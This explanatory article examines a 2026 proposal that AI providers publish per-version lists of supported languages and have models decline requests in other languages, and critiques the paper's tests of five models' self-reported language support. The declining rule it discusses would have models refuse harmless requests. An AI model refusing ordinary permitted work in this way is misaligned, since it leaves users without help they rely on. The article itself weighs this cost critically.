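# Versioned disclosure of the languages an AI model supports, and declining requests in the others

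## The proposal and the terms it depends on

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will try to answer requests in almost any language. How good the answer is depends heavily on the language, and users often have no way to find out beforehand. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) proposes that the provider, the company or institute that builds and releases a model, publish a separate list of supported languages for each version. The model would then decline requests it cannot handle reliably in a given language.

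The proposal is a sketch more than a specification, taking up three paragraphs near the end of a position paper. Besides the support list, Mukherjee and colleagues want an evaluation card for each language, with results on the quality and safety of the model's output, in place of headline claims about "100+ languages". Providers should also document when they consider support inadequate and when the model should decline. A model that declines should offer a fallback, such as suggesting a language it handles better, asking the user to clarify, or pointing to a human who can help. Mukherjee and colleagues present these measures as a way to limit harm while the capability is missing, and they still want providers to build it.

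The paper's word for declining is "refusal". In AI safety, that word usually means turning down a harmful request, such as one for hate speech. Here, the model may refuse a harmless request because it isn't competent in the language.

Mukherjee and colleagues write at one point that models should decline all languages outside the list, but they later raise a case that makes this rule look too blunt. Mirandese, a small language of north-eastern Portugal, and Asturian, from northern Spain, are close relatives of Portuguese and Spanish. A model that is strong in the two big languages may follow an instruction in Mirandese well enough and still write terrible Mirandese. Mukherjee and colleagues offer no formula for weighing the possible harm to a speaker against the possible use when deciding whether to list such a language. They ask only that providers be open about how they decided. The decision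 matters a lot because declining a whole language also takes away the tasks the model can do in it.

### Why there is no list to look up

Most software that supports Welsh does so because somebody decided that it should and paid a translator. Language models mostly acquired some ability in many languages as a by-product of training on enormous quantities of multilingual web text. Mukherjee and colleagues call this incidental multilingualism and contrast it with multilingualism by design, where builders set explicit goals for each language and let those goals shape the data, training, evaluation and release. Their example of a step towards design is Aya, a project of the AI company Cohere, whose Aya-23 model was limited to 23 chosen languages so that it would do better in them.

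Developers who try to train a model on only one language end up including others. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) examined six collections of supposedly English training text. They estimated that each held between 300,000 and 406 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in other languages, although one had already been automatically filtered to keep only English. This text also affected what models could do. T5, which was trained on the filtered collection, beat a purpose-built multilingual model at labelling parts of speech in German and Portuguese. Blevins and Zettlemoyer conclude that no model trained at this scale is truly monolingual.

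The phrase "incidental multilingualism" has a forerunner in "incidental bilingualism", which Briakou, Cherry and Foster used in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023). To find out how PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, had learned to translate when nobody had deliberately given it translations to learn from, they searched its training data for English text next to text in 44 other languages. Only 0.34% of the training passages contained a translated sentence pair, but these passages held over 30 million pairs, with at least thousands for every language. They then trained small models without the pairs. For a model of one billion parameters, translation into English from high-resource languages dropped by 7.4 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation. At eight billion parameters the loss was about two or three points, so accidental translations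 explain part of the ability, and probably a smaller part as models grow.

Both studies concern models that are now several generations old, but Mukherjee and colleagues hold that the pattern persists in today's models. If they are right, a provider has to test its model to draw up its support list and cannot copy the list from its training plan. A list of every language in the training data would be far too long, and a list of the languages the provider targeted would leave out some that the model handles well enough.

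### Low-resource languages and resource classes

Testing matters most for low-resource languages, which have little digital text or data to train on. A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares two national languages, one with 29 million native speakers and two million Wikipedia articles, and the other with 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles.

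Joshi and colleagues also created the scale that Mukherjee and colleagues use to group their results. For each language, Joshi's team counted the labelled datasets (text that people have annotated for some task) in two research catalogues and used the number of Wikipedia pages to estimate the amount of plain text. They then sorted the languages into six resource classes, from 0, with the least data, to 5, with the most.

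| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Indonesian, Afrikaans, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 holds 88% of the languages they counted. The scale is rough, however. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) criticises it for relying on a partial set of repositories, so datasets hosted elsewhere aren't counted. The classes are also more than six years old. They describe data, so a class can suggest where a model will be weak but can't establish whether the model supports a particular language.

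### Codes and scripts

A support list also needs to identify each language clearly, usually with codes from the international standard ISO 639. ISO 639-1 gives two-letter codes to fewer than two hundred languages, such as "cy" for Welsh and "sq" for Albanian. ISO 639-3 gives three-letter codes to more than 7,000, many of which have no two-letter code. In one of the tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to give the ISO 639-1 code for the language of an Asturian sentence. It answered "ast", which identifies the language correctly but is not an ISO 639-1 code.

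Some codes cover a macrolanguage, which is a group of related languages. "Akan" (aka) includes Twi (twi) and Fanti (fat). "Albanian" (sqi) includes Tosk (als), the basis of the standard language, along with Gheg (aln) and two smaller varieties. Listing the broad name can therefore imply support for varieties that nobody has tested. *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) notes that FLORES-200, a widely used translation test set, contains text labelled Akan and text labelled Twi but none labelled Fanti. A provider that tested on FLORES-200 and then listed "Akan" would have no separate evidence about Fanti.

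Kurdish has the same problem, and it is also written in more than one script. According to *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), Aya-101, an earlier Cohere model, treats Kurdish as one language. NLLB, a translation model from Meta, separates Kurmanji in Latin letters (kmr_Latn) from Sorani in Arabic letters (ckb_Arab). "Kurdish: supported" would therefore mean different things for the two models. NLLB's longer labels are clumsy, but they record the script, which matters because a model can do well in one script and badly in another.

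Tools also do not always follow the standard. Kargaran and colleagues found one that uses "als" for Alemannic German, although ISO 639-3 assigns that code to Tosk Albanian, and another that uses the code for Kurdish in general to mean only Northern Kurdish. Anyone who matches codes between tools without checking them can mislabel Albanian as German.

### How software recognises a language

Hiring speakers of two hundred languages every time a model changes is impractical, so researchers use language identification software, which guesses the language a text is written in. Mukherjee and colleagues use GlotLID, which Kargaran and colleagues built. It breaks a sentence into words and runs of two to five characters, then looks up a list of numbers that it learned for each piece during training. It averages these lists, and a simple classifier turns the average into a probability for each language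 it covers. GlotLID's training corpus contained 289 million sentences in 1,832 languages.

The last step is a rule with a threshold. Write P(l | s) for the probability that sentence s is in language l, and θ for the lowest confidence the user will accept:

- if the highest P(l | s) is at least θ, the label is that language;
- otherwise the label is "undetermined".

Kargaran and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5. A higher one gives fewer wrong labels and more blanks.

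Macrolanguages also cause trouble here. Suppose the program gives a sentence a probability of 0.40 for Twi and 0.35 for Akan. With θ at 0.5 the result is "undetermined", although three quarters of the probability went to what is, for most purposes, the right answer. Adding the two probabilities together under "Akan" solves this. According to *GlotCC* (2024), GlotLID's developers dealt with the overlap in later versions by relabelling some broad codes as one of their member languages, merging others (Dari and Iranian Persian became Persian) and deleting a few. The same sentence can therefore get different labels from different versions of GlotLID, even if the model that wrote it hasn't changed.

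Another weakness particularly affects small languages. If the tool wasn't trained on a language, it may label text in that language as a close relative that it was trained on, which researchers call an out-of-model cousin error. Reducing this risk is one reason to train on so many languages. Even when a label such as Welsh is correct, it means only that the text looks like Welsh. The text could still be ungrammatical, false, or a fluent answer to a different question.

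### Three meanings of "support"

Mukherjee and colleagues separate three things that people mean when they say a model supports a language. Take Welsh.

The simplest kind of support is declared support. Welsh, for example, has declared support if a model names it when asked which languages it supports. But the model generates this answer the way it generates any other text, without consulting a list, and the answer can change with the wording of the question. Stable support is therefore stricter and covers only the languages a model names every time it is asked.

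Another measure of support is which languages the model can write recognisably. A tester can ask the model for a sentence in Welsh, for example, and run the result through language identification. In the experiment, a language counts as confirmed support if the model both named it and wrote it recognisably.

Most users care about whether the model can reliably do something useful in Welsh. This is task-specific support, and it can differ from one task to the next. A model might translate a Welsh news story into English well but write a formal letter in Welsh badly.

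When Mukherjee and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 4 Maverick whether it could write or speak Welsh, it answered no. Yet it correctly translated "Wyt ti'n byw yma?" as "Do you live here?", with the instructions also in Welsh. They count this as a contradiction, which seems a little harsh because the question was about writing and speaking, while the test was of reading. Translating four easy words also doesn't show how well the model would handle a Welsh tenancy agreement. But the example shows why a bare "yes" or "no" beside a language is hard to interpret.

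In a footnote they also mention official support, meaning a list in the provider's own documents, and say that no major provider publishes one. That is too strong as a general claim, since Llama 3.2, an earlier Meta model, has eight officially supported languages according to *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*. Welsh is not among them. Under the proposal, the official list would fix the support frontier, the boundary between the languages a given version supports and those it does not. The list's value would depend on the evidence behind it. If the provider simply asked the model which languages it supports, the list would be as unstable as the model's answers. If the provider relied on language identification alone, the list would include languages in which the output looks right but is useless.

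### Earlier calls for disclosure

The demand that companies name their languages is older than the 2026 paper. Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) made it in *Lost in Translation*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation in Washington. Their main concern was content analysis, such as software that decides which social media posts to remove. They asked companies to disclose how and in which languages they use language models, and which languages the models were trained on. They also complained that Meta and Google were competing to cover more languages, 200 or 1,000, when it was unclear what either company meant by a model "working" in a language. They wanted human reviewers proficient in the language to be available when people appeal an automated decision, which is similar to the human fallback in the newer proposal.

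Cohere's researchers have repeatedly called for this kind of reporting. Cohere Labs' *The AI Language Gap* (2024) set out the general problem for policymakers, and later that year *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) called reporting on language coverage "critical". The fullest proposal, *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, May 2025), recommends that policymakers encourage providers to report which languages each model family supports and how well it performs in each. Cohere sells language models and has put more work into multilingual ones than most, so it would likely look good under such a rule, but the reasoning is sound regardless. The paper argues that presence in the training data is a poor test of support, since nearly every model has seen many languages by accident, and that it is more useful to know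 how much deliberate effort a language received and what the evaluations found, including on safety. With that information researchers could compare models fairly, and a government could run its own tests on the models that list its language.

In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, which appeared shortly before the 2026 proposal, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) ask companies to publish the detailed results of their multilingual evaluations at regular intervals and to let independent evaluators run their own tests, but they do not ask for a support list.

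Mukherjee and colleagues add that the list of supported languages should be tied to a model version and that requests in other languages should be declined. The 2025 recommendation refers to model families, which can include releases of very different sizes and dates. An organisation that builds a product on a model, the deployer, may have checked the model's Welsh on one release and needs to know whether it is still good enough in the next. The deployer could find this out from a list tied to the version, provided that someone reran the tests.

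Declining requests in unlisted languages is a bigger change than publishing the list. A person typing Welsh into a phone doesn't read the technical reports that researchers and procurement officers do, but would see a decline at the moment it matters. A short list also does much more harm to users if the model declines everything outside it. Peppin and colleagues observed in 2025 that the French company Mistral claimed support for only a handful of languages, while people relied on its models in many others, more heavily than on some models built to be multilingual. That gap has little practical effect while the list is only a document. If the models declined requests in those other languages, their users would lose a tool they evidently found useful.

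## What models say they support and what they can do

The easiest way to draw up a support list would be to ask the model. Mukherjee and colleagues tried this with five large models current in early 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B. They then tested the same models on tasks in about 200 languages and compared the results with the lists. The lists changed so much with the wording of the question that no provider could sensibly publish them, and the models could often work in languages they had left out. But parts of the method are weak, and some of the paper's most striking examples prove unsound on inspection.

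### Twenty wordings of one question

Each of the five models received 20 English prompts asking for a list of the languages it supports, with their ISO codes, in JSON, a text format that software can read. Some prompts asked directly, and others added a simple scenario, such as a buyer who needs the list for procurement. No model refused any of the prompts.

Mukherjee and colleagues had no complete official lists to check the model's answers against, so they tested for confirmed support instead. They asked the model for a sentence in every language on each of its 20 lists and ran each sentence through GlotLID. A language that appeared on 15 lists was therefore tested 15 times.

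They sum up the 20 lists with two numbers. The union, U, counts the languages that appear on at least one list, and the intersection, I, counts those that appear on every list. Suppose a model gives three lists:

- English, French, Welsh
- English, French
- English, Welsh, Zulu

Four languages appear on at least one of the three lists, so U = 4. Only English appears on all three, so I = 1 and I/U = 0.25. A model that always gave the same list would have an I/U of 1.

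In the results below, raw figures use the models' unedited lists, and confirmed figures count only languages that passed the sentence check. The last two columns come from follow-up tests on each model's confirmed languages.

| Model | Raw I/U | Confirmed I/U | Answers "yes" when asked about the language | Gives the right language code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28/187 | 25/134 | 0.995 | 0.583 |
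| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38/187 | 33/140 | 0.889 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9/18 | 9/17 | 0.956 | 0.739 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1/183 | 1/134 | 0.640 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 7/41 | 7/35 | 0.700 | 0.557 |

GPT-5.4's lists included 187 languages in total, but only 28 were on every list. Llama's lists ranged from one language to 183, and only English was on all of them. The sentence check removed 53 languages from GPT-5.4's combined list, 47 from Claude's and 49 from Llama's, but only one from Gemini's, which was already short.

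Gemini has the best I/U of the five, but the ratio is a poor measure of quality because a model that always answered "English" would get a perfect score.

### One odd reply can empty the intersection

If a fourth reply in the toy example were so garbled that software could extract no languages from it, the intersection would fall to zero, even though the other three lists hadn't changed. Something similar happened when Mukherjee and colleagues tested five smaller models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B all ended with an intersection of zero because at least one wording had produced a refusal, a very different list or no readable list at all. The failures of Haiku and Llama often involved badly formed JSON. Mukherjee's team point out in their appendix that GlotLID didn't cause these results, since the intersections were empty before it processed any text. But badly formed JSON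 isn't evidence about which languages a model supports either.

For each of the five large models, at least one language appears on every list, so all of their replies were readable. A single short reply could still remove most of the languages from a model's intersection. Llama's intersection of one language could result from a single list that contained only English, and that list might have been just a sample entry in the requested format.

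It would be more informative to report how often each language appears. The union counts every language that appears at all, the intersection counts those that appear 20 times out of 20, and everything in between gets lost. To see how much this matters, suppose that each list includes a given language with probability p, independently of the other lists. Then:

- the chance that the language is in the union is 1 − (1 − p)^20;
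- the chance that it is in the intersection is p^20.

A language with a 95% chance of appearing on each list (p = 0.95) has only a 36% chance of being in the intersection of all 20, while one with a 10% chance (p = 0.1) has an 88% chance of being in the union. More wordings would enlarge the union and shrink the intersection even if the model stayed the same, so I/U partly reflects the decision to use 20 prompts. These percentages assume that replies are independent. Real replies aren't, because a short list omits many languages at once, but the intersection and union still exaggerate the instability.

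A rule such as "named on at least 18 of 20 lists" would still work if one or two replies were garbled. The paper's tables give counts only for the two extremes, but its data are public, so anyone could work out the counts in between.

### Asking about one language at a time

The follow-up tests covered only the languages in each model's confirmed union. For each language, Mukherjee and colleagues asked the model whether it could write or speak it, yes or no. A "no" contradicts both the model's list and its own sentence. Llama answered "no" about 36% of the time and Qwen 30%, while GPT-5.4 almost never did.

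GPT-5.4's score of 0.995 is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because "yes" was the right answer to every question in the test. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 1. For a proposal that depends on models declining requests, the worrying mistake is a "yes" about a language that the model writes badly. Finding those mistakes would require questions about languages outside the confirmed set, perhaps including a few invented ones.

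The other test gave the model a short text and asked for only the ISO 639-1 code of its language. Scores ran from 0.557 to 0.739, and Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that models claim to support languages they can't reliably identify. But many languages have no ISO 639-1 code, so a model can't both follow the instruction and identify the language. The stated scoring rule is that the code must be exactly right, which doesn't specify what counts as right for these languages. In the appendix, they treat Gemini's three-letter "ast" for Asturian as correct, so the scoring may have been lenient.

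Another experiment suggests that the scores are too low. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's older GPT-5 on text in 1,351 languages. It scored 70.3 on F1, a 100-point measure that combines the share of a tool's labels that are right with the share of each language's text that it finds. On 76 languages that most identification tools cover, GPT-5 scored 91.8, close to GlotLID's 93.5. The data and measures differ from those in Mukherjee's test, but it still seems unlikely that the newer GPT-5.4 would manage only 58% on 134 languages that it had itself named and written, or that Gemini would mislabel a quarter of the text in its 17 confirmed languages. Some of these errors probably come from the scoring.

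However, GPT-5 scored only 66.6 on African languages in the same experiment, while GlotLID, a far smaller program, scored 90.6.

### Work in 203 languages

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested the models on several kinds of task in the languages of FLORES-200. They count 203 languages, but a few are counted twice because they appear in two scripts. Kargaran and colleagues find 196 distinct languages among the 204 combinations of language and script in the full set.

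The models had to write a story of four to six sentences suited to the culture of the language's speakers, and hold a practice conversation with a learner. They also translated between English and each language in both directions, and wrote Python programs from descriptions in each language. A final task, in 141 languages, was to write something longer, such as an email asking a former professor for career advice.

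The researchers used GlotLID to check whether the stories, conversations and longer texts were in the requested language. For translations, they also used chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters and words it shares with a reference translation. For programs, they checked whether Python could parse the code and whether it passed a set of tests.

| Model | Translation from English (chrF++) | Translation into English (chrF++) | Programs that passed the tests | Long texts in the right language, class 0 | Long texts in the right language, class 1 |
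|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 45.5 | 0.760 | 0.739 | 0.883 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.0 | 31.1 | 0.855 | 0.868 | 0.908 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.0 | 29.3 | 0.645 | 0.893 | 0.908 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.6 | 24.3 | 0.651 | 0.696 | 0.864 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 25.0 | 31.1 | 0.594 | 0.765 | 0.713 |

No model led on every task. GPT-5.4 had the best translation scores, and Claude wrote the most working programs. Gemini was best at staying in the right language in class 0, the class with the fewest resources, and tied with Claude in class 1. The five models differed little in classes 2 to 4, and all of them wrote nearly everything in the right language in class 5, the class with the most resources. On this measure, the choice of model matters more to a buyer who needs a class 0 language than to one who needs a class 5 language such as Spanish.

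Gemini's result is the strongest evidence against relying on self-declared lists. Its 20 lists named only 18 languages in total. The long-writing task covered 82 languages in classes 0 and 1, so at least 64 of them were on none of its lists, but about nine in ten of its texts in those classes were in the right language. GPT-5.4 named ten times as many languages and did worse in both classes. A text in the right language can still be poor, and the task included only 14 class 0 languages. Still, a deployer who relied on Gemini's lists would have ruled out dozens of languages that deserved a proper test.

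### Answering instead of declining

Models typically attempted over 94% of requests for stories, conversations, translations and programs, and often over 98%, but they got far fewer right. Mukherjee and colleagues see this as the central danger, because the user gets an answer with no warning that it may be wrong. Only Llama and Qwen, the two models whose weights anyone can download, regularly refused to write stories and conversations.

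The prompts encouraged some of this. Those for stories and translations allow the model to reply "unable to perform this task". The conversation prompt has no such line, and the programming prompt requires the model to return only code, so a model that follows it can't decline. The evidence is better for translation, where the option to decline is explicit, although even that prompt is clumsily worded. It calls for the stock reply "if that's the case", with no explanation of what the case is.

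Some of the wrong answers come from programming mistakes rather than weak language skills. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's programs were valid Python, but only 76% passed the tests. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that models can write plausible Python without fully understanding the task description. That may be right, but models also write buggy programs from English descriptions, and the overall score combines misunderstood descriptions with programming mistakes.

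The translation scores have a different problem, since chrF++ penalises anything that isn't in the reference. When Claude translated an Acehnese sentence, it first remarked that the text was in Acehnese. Such remarks would have lowered Claude's score even where the translation was perfect, unless someone removed them before scoring. This might help explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the smaller models, scored 56.8 for translation into English, well above all five large models. These scores are a poor basis for ranking the models as translators.

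### Prompts that a machine translated

Mukherjee and colleagues used a version of NLLB, a machine translation model, to produce these prompts in 202 languages. If NLLB garbled a prompt, the tested model could fail a task it would have managed with a clear one.

They address this worry in an appendix, where they ran the 1,010 translated prompts through COMETKiwi, which estimates translation quality without a reference. Average quality was 0.488 in class 0 and 0.591 in class 1, compared with 0.821 in class 4. But within the two poorest classes, prompt quality correlated only weakly with success, at 0.21 to 0.34 for most tasks and 0.04 for translation from English. When they read the worst-scoring prompts in these classes, they found obvious repeated fragments in only two, one in Fon and one in Cantonese. Most of the others were partly untranslated. They conclude that translation errors add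 noise but don't explain the whole gap between rich and poor languages.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the check is weaker than it appears. COMETKiwi is probably least reliable in the languages that NLLB translates worst, and noisy quality scores would hide a strong relationship. Mukherjee's team also report that the long-writing prompts closely matched the originals after round-trip translation, with a chrF++ of about 92 in class 0, but a prompt left in English by mistake would also score well.

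Bad translation can even make the task easier. In one published example, the Bugis sentence comes with instructions in English. In another, the instructions meant to be in Acehnese are in Indonesian, which has far more speakers. The scores for small languages could therefore be too high in some cases and too low in others.

### How much to trust GlotLID's labels

Nearly everything except the raw lists and the programs depends on GlotLID, so Mukherjee and colleagues audited it with text whose language they already knew, using ten samples in each of 201 languages. GlotLID gave exactly the expected code for 81.4% of the 2,010 samples, made no decision on 9.1%, and gave a different code for the remaining one in ten or so. It matched 86.5% of the samples in the languages of the long-writing task. It did no worse on the lowest-resource languages, matching 90.0% in class 0 and 88.5% in class 1.

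The researchers note that some mismatches are harmless, because GlotLID and the test set divide dialects or scripts differently. An initial check found about 13 languages with this problem. If all ten samples in each were wrongly counted as mismatches, correcting them would raise the 81.4% to roughly 88%.

GlotLID recognised 90% of genuine class 0 text and 89% of Gemini's long writing in that class. In class 1, Gemini and Claude both scored slightly higher than genuine text. The two models may already be as good as this test can measure, in which case it can't show which is better or how far either is from perfect.

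GlotLID does much worse on messy web text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues asked native speakers to label lines of web text in 109 language varieties. On the lines in languages it covers, the latest version of GlotLID scored an F1 of 68.6, compared with 96.5 on an updated FLORES set. A model's sentences are tidier than the average web page, so the higher figure is probably a better guide to how well GlotLID would identify their language. But a model's sentences can be short, and GlotLID's developers advise against using it on very short sentences. They also warn that no single confidence threshold suits every language. A confidence of 0.6 is high for a language with a very close relative, such as Dyula, which is easily confused with Bambara, but even 0.9 may not be high for another language.

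Identification errors don't explain why the intersections are so small. To stay in the confirmed intersection, a language had to pass the sentence check all 20 times. If GlotLID failed at random on 19% of sentences, a language would have less than a 2% chance of passing every time, yet 25 of GPT-5.4's 28 languages did. GlotLID almost never fails on the big languages that are on every list. Its errors are concentrated in certain smaller languages, where they can remove a language from the union.

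### Did the models really leave out Albanian and Akan?

Mukherjee and colleagues back their argument with 14 short cases in which a model's behaviour conflicts with its stated language support. In several of them, a model "excludes" a language from its "claimed frontier" and then handles it anyway. This happens with Albanian for Claude, Gemini and Qwen, and with Akan for Claude and Llama.

The "claimed frontier" in these cases is the confirmed union, which isn't the same as what the model claimed. Albanian could be missing because the model never named it, because the model wrote it unrecognisably, or because GlotLID recognised it but gave it a different code. Claude named 187 languages over its 20 lists, and it would be surprising if Albanian, a national language, was never one of them.

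A mismatch of codes is a plausible alternative. A model that lists Albanian will normally give the code "sq", which corresponds to the broad "sqi", while GlotLID may label standard Albanian text as Tosk, "als". Kargaran and colleagues' original GlotLID had labels for both. According to GlotLID's documentation, version 3 dropped the codes for macrolanguages, so it could not label any Albanian sentence "sqi", however well the model wrote it. It would similarly label an Akan sentence as Twi or Fanti. A script that required identical codes would then fail both languages every time. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their own automatic matching can miss pairs like these.

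Mukherjee's team must have matched at least some of the broad codes, though they may have missed others. Arabic and Chinese are macrolanguages too, and Gemini's 18 languages almost certainly included both, but the sentence check removed only one language from Gemini's list. Gemini and Qwen also listed few enough languages that they could have left Albanian out. The raw lists in the public data would show whether they did.

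GPT-5.4 lost 53 languages in the sentence check. Even if these included all 13 or so languages with harmless mismatches, differences in labelling would explain only about a quarter of the loss.

### Denials that weren't denials

In other cases, a model answers "no" when asked about a language and then translates from it, as Llama did with Welsh. The example for GPT-5.4 is Tagalog, but "no" was a sensible answer there because the prompt didn't name the language. The question was whether the model could write or speak "Q34057", the number for Tagalog in the online database Wikidata.

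The mistake can't have been common among the tested languages. GPT-5.4 answered yes for nearly every language in its confirmed union, which means few other names can have been unreadable. Llama's confirmed union was the same size, so its many denials need a different explanation.

Qwen said it couldn't write or speak Banjar, a language of Indonesian Borneo, and then correctly translated "Hari ini adalah hari pertama Nin di sekolah". But that sentence is ordinary Indonesian, so translating it doesn't show that Qwen knows Banjar. Qwen also denied knowing Asturian before translating "El fueu siempre ye peligrosu" as "Fire is always dangerous", which anyone who knows a little Spanish could do.

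The texts are also very easy. Half of the 14 cases use versions of one sentence about a child called Nin starting school, and two others use the Albanian for "I love you". Claude translated the Bugis version of the Nin sentence as "That is the beginning of schooling for Nin", which seems to leave out the word "day".

The strongest case is Claude's Acehnese. Claude answered that it could not write or speak the language, but when given the Nin sentence, it correctly identified the language and translated the sentence well. Because it identified Acehnese, a lucky guess from Indonesian is unlikely. As with Llama's Welsh, though, Claude's answer about its ability could still be accurate if it reads the language better than it writes it.

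### What a model's own answer is worth

Some of the results don't depend on the doubtful parts of the method. The raw lists came from a question in English, without translated prompts or GlotLID, and they still differed widely. GPT-5.4, Claude and Llama each listed dozens of languages that their own sentences didn't confirm, and mismatched codes can't explain most of these, even with a generous allowance. Gemini left out dozens of languages that it could usually write. Llama denied supporting more than a third of the languages that it had both listed and written.

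A model's own answer is therefore a poor substitute for a published list, at least for models of early 2026. Newer models may be more consistent. GPT-5.4 kept 25 languages in its confirmed intersection where the smaller GPT-4.1 mini kept seven, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept 33 where Claude Haiku 4.5 kept none. A provider could also make the answers perfectly consistent by training the model to recite a fixed list, or by putting the list in the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, but the model would then only be repeating the provider's list.

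## What providers publish today

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a list of supported languages, Google has a list for Gemini, and in October 2026 Meta published a much more detailed one for a newer model. Mukherjee and colleagues are therefore wrong to say in a footnote that no major provider publishes such a list, and Llama 4 is one of the five models they tested. Their narrower complaint that documentation is incomplete is more accurate, because providers tend either to name many languages without evidence or to give evidence for only a few.

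### What a list commits a provider to

Google's documentation for cloud customers has one list of 109 languages for all Gemini models, counting simplified and traditional Chinese as one. According to Google, every Gemini model can understand all of them, and every model that can reply in text can also reply in them. The page has no date, but it includes Gemini 4 Argon, which came out in autumn 2026.

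It also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much older model that Google built to be cheap. The two are probably not equally good at Krio, the lingua franca of Sierra Leone, or Dhivehi, the national language of the Maldives. Google gives no scores that would show the difference, and no record of when it added each language. Google claims "over 140 languages" for its open Gemma 3 models but names none of them on the page.

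The entries are also broad. "Kurdish", for example, is listed without a script or variety. The list gives Hebrew the code "iw", which the ISO standard replaced with "he" decades ago. In *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026), IBM uses "he" in its list of 52 "enhanced-support" languages for a family of search models. A program that compared the two lists by code would treat Hebrew as two languages.

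Meta's model card for Llama 4, which appears in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, lists 12 supported languages. Six are European (English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, German and Italian), and the others are Arabic, Hindi, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Tagalog. Meta calls use in any other language out of scope, although it trained the models on text in 200 languages. Developers may train Llama 4 further for another language, but they are then responsible for its safety in that language.

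Google lists the languages its models can handle, while Meta lists those it takes responsibility for supporting, so the length of a list is a poor guide to a model's ability. Google's list is nine times as long as Meta's, but in the long-writing test by Mukherjee and colleagues, Gemini's lead over Llama was small for class 1 languages and moderate for class 0 languages.

### Lists against self-reports

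The models' own answers don't match either list. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is on Google's page, named 18 languages in total when asked 20 times, so it left out at least 91 of the 109. Llama 4 Maverick named up to 183 languages, at least 171 of which Meta doesn't support.

Alibaba's Qwen may resemble Gemini. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a technical report from Meta, states that the Qwen3 family covers 119 languages, while the later Qwen 3.5 397B named 41 across its 20 lists. This comparison is looser because the models are from different generations.

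Most of Llama's denials in the yes-or-no test agreed with Meta's list. Llama answered "no" for about 48 of 134 languages, and at least 36 of those aren't among Meta's 12. Mukherjee and colleagues counted every "no" as wrong, because the model had already named the language and written a recognisable sentence in it. Judged by Meta's list, however, most of Llama's mistakes were "yes" answers, because it answered "yes" for the other 86 or so languages and Meta puts at least 74 of those out of scope.

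Meta offers developers a sample system prompt for steering Llama 4, published on the model's card in Microsoft's catalogue. A system prompt is the hidden instructions that accompany a conversation. The sample names the 12 languages that Llama 4 speaks, then instructs the model to respond in whatever language the user speaks. These two instructions conflict when a user writes in a language outside the 12, such as Welsh, and the prompt doesn't mention declining.

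### Scores for each language

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* has what the Gemini and Llama 4 lists lack, a score for each language. The page is undated and covers four current Claude models in 15 languages, including English. The scores come from Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages, and Anthropic gives each one as a percentage of the same model's English score. Four of the 15 languages show the pattern:

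| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Fable 5.2 scores only 1.5% lower in Yoruba than in English, but Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four models, scores 13% lower. In Spanish, the two models are less than two points apart. This is good evidence against publishing one list of supported languages for a whole family of models, as Google does, because the models differ most in the languages where users most need a warning.

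Percentages of an English score are easy to misread. Suppose Haiku answers 85% of the English questions correctly. Its Yoruba score, at 87% of the English score, would be about 74%, so its wrong answers would rise from 15 in every 100 to 26. Guessing among four options would get 25% right, which is 29% of that English score. Anthropic doesn't give the English scores on the page, so readers can't do this calculation with the real figures.

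Anthropic ran the models at their highest effort setting, so a deployer who uses a lower setting may see larger gaps. A multiple-choice test measures how well a model reads Yoruba and reasons about the question, but not how well it writes Yoruba.

Anthropic says that, beyond the 15 languages, Claude works in most world languages that use standard Unicode characters. Taken literally, that would be more than 3,500 languages, about twice as many as GlotLID was built to recognise. Anthropic advises customers to test any language they need. It could run some of those tests itself, because Global-MMLU already has questions in another 27 languages.

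### A list with a published rule

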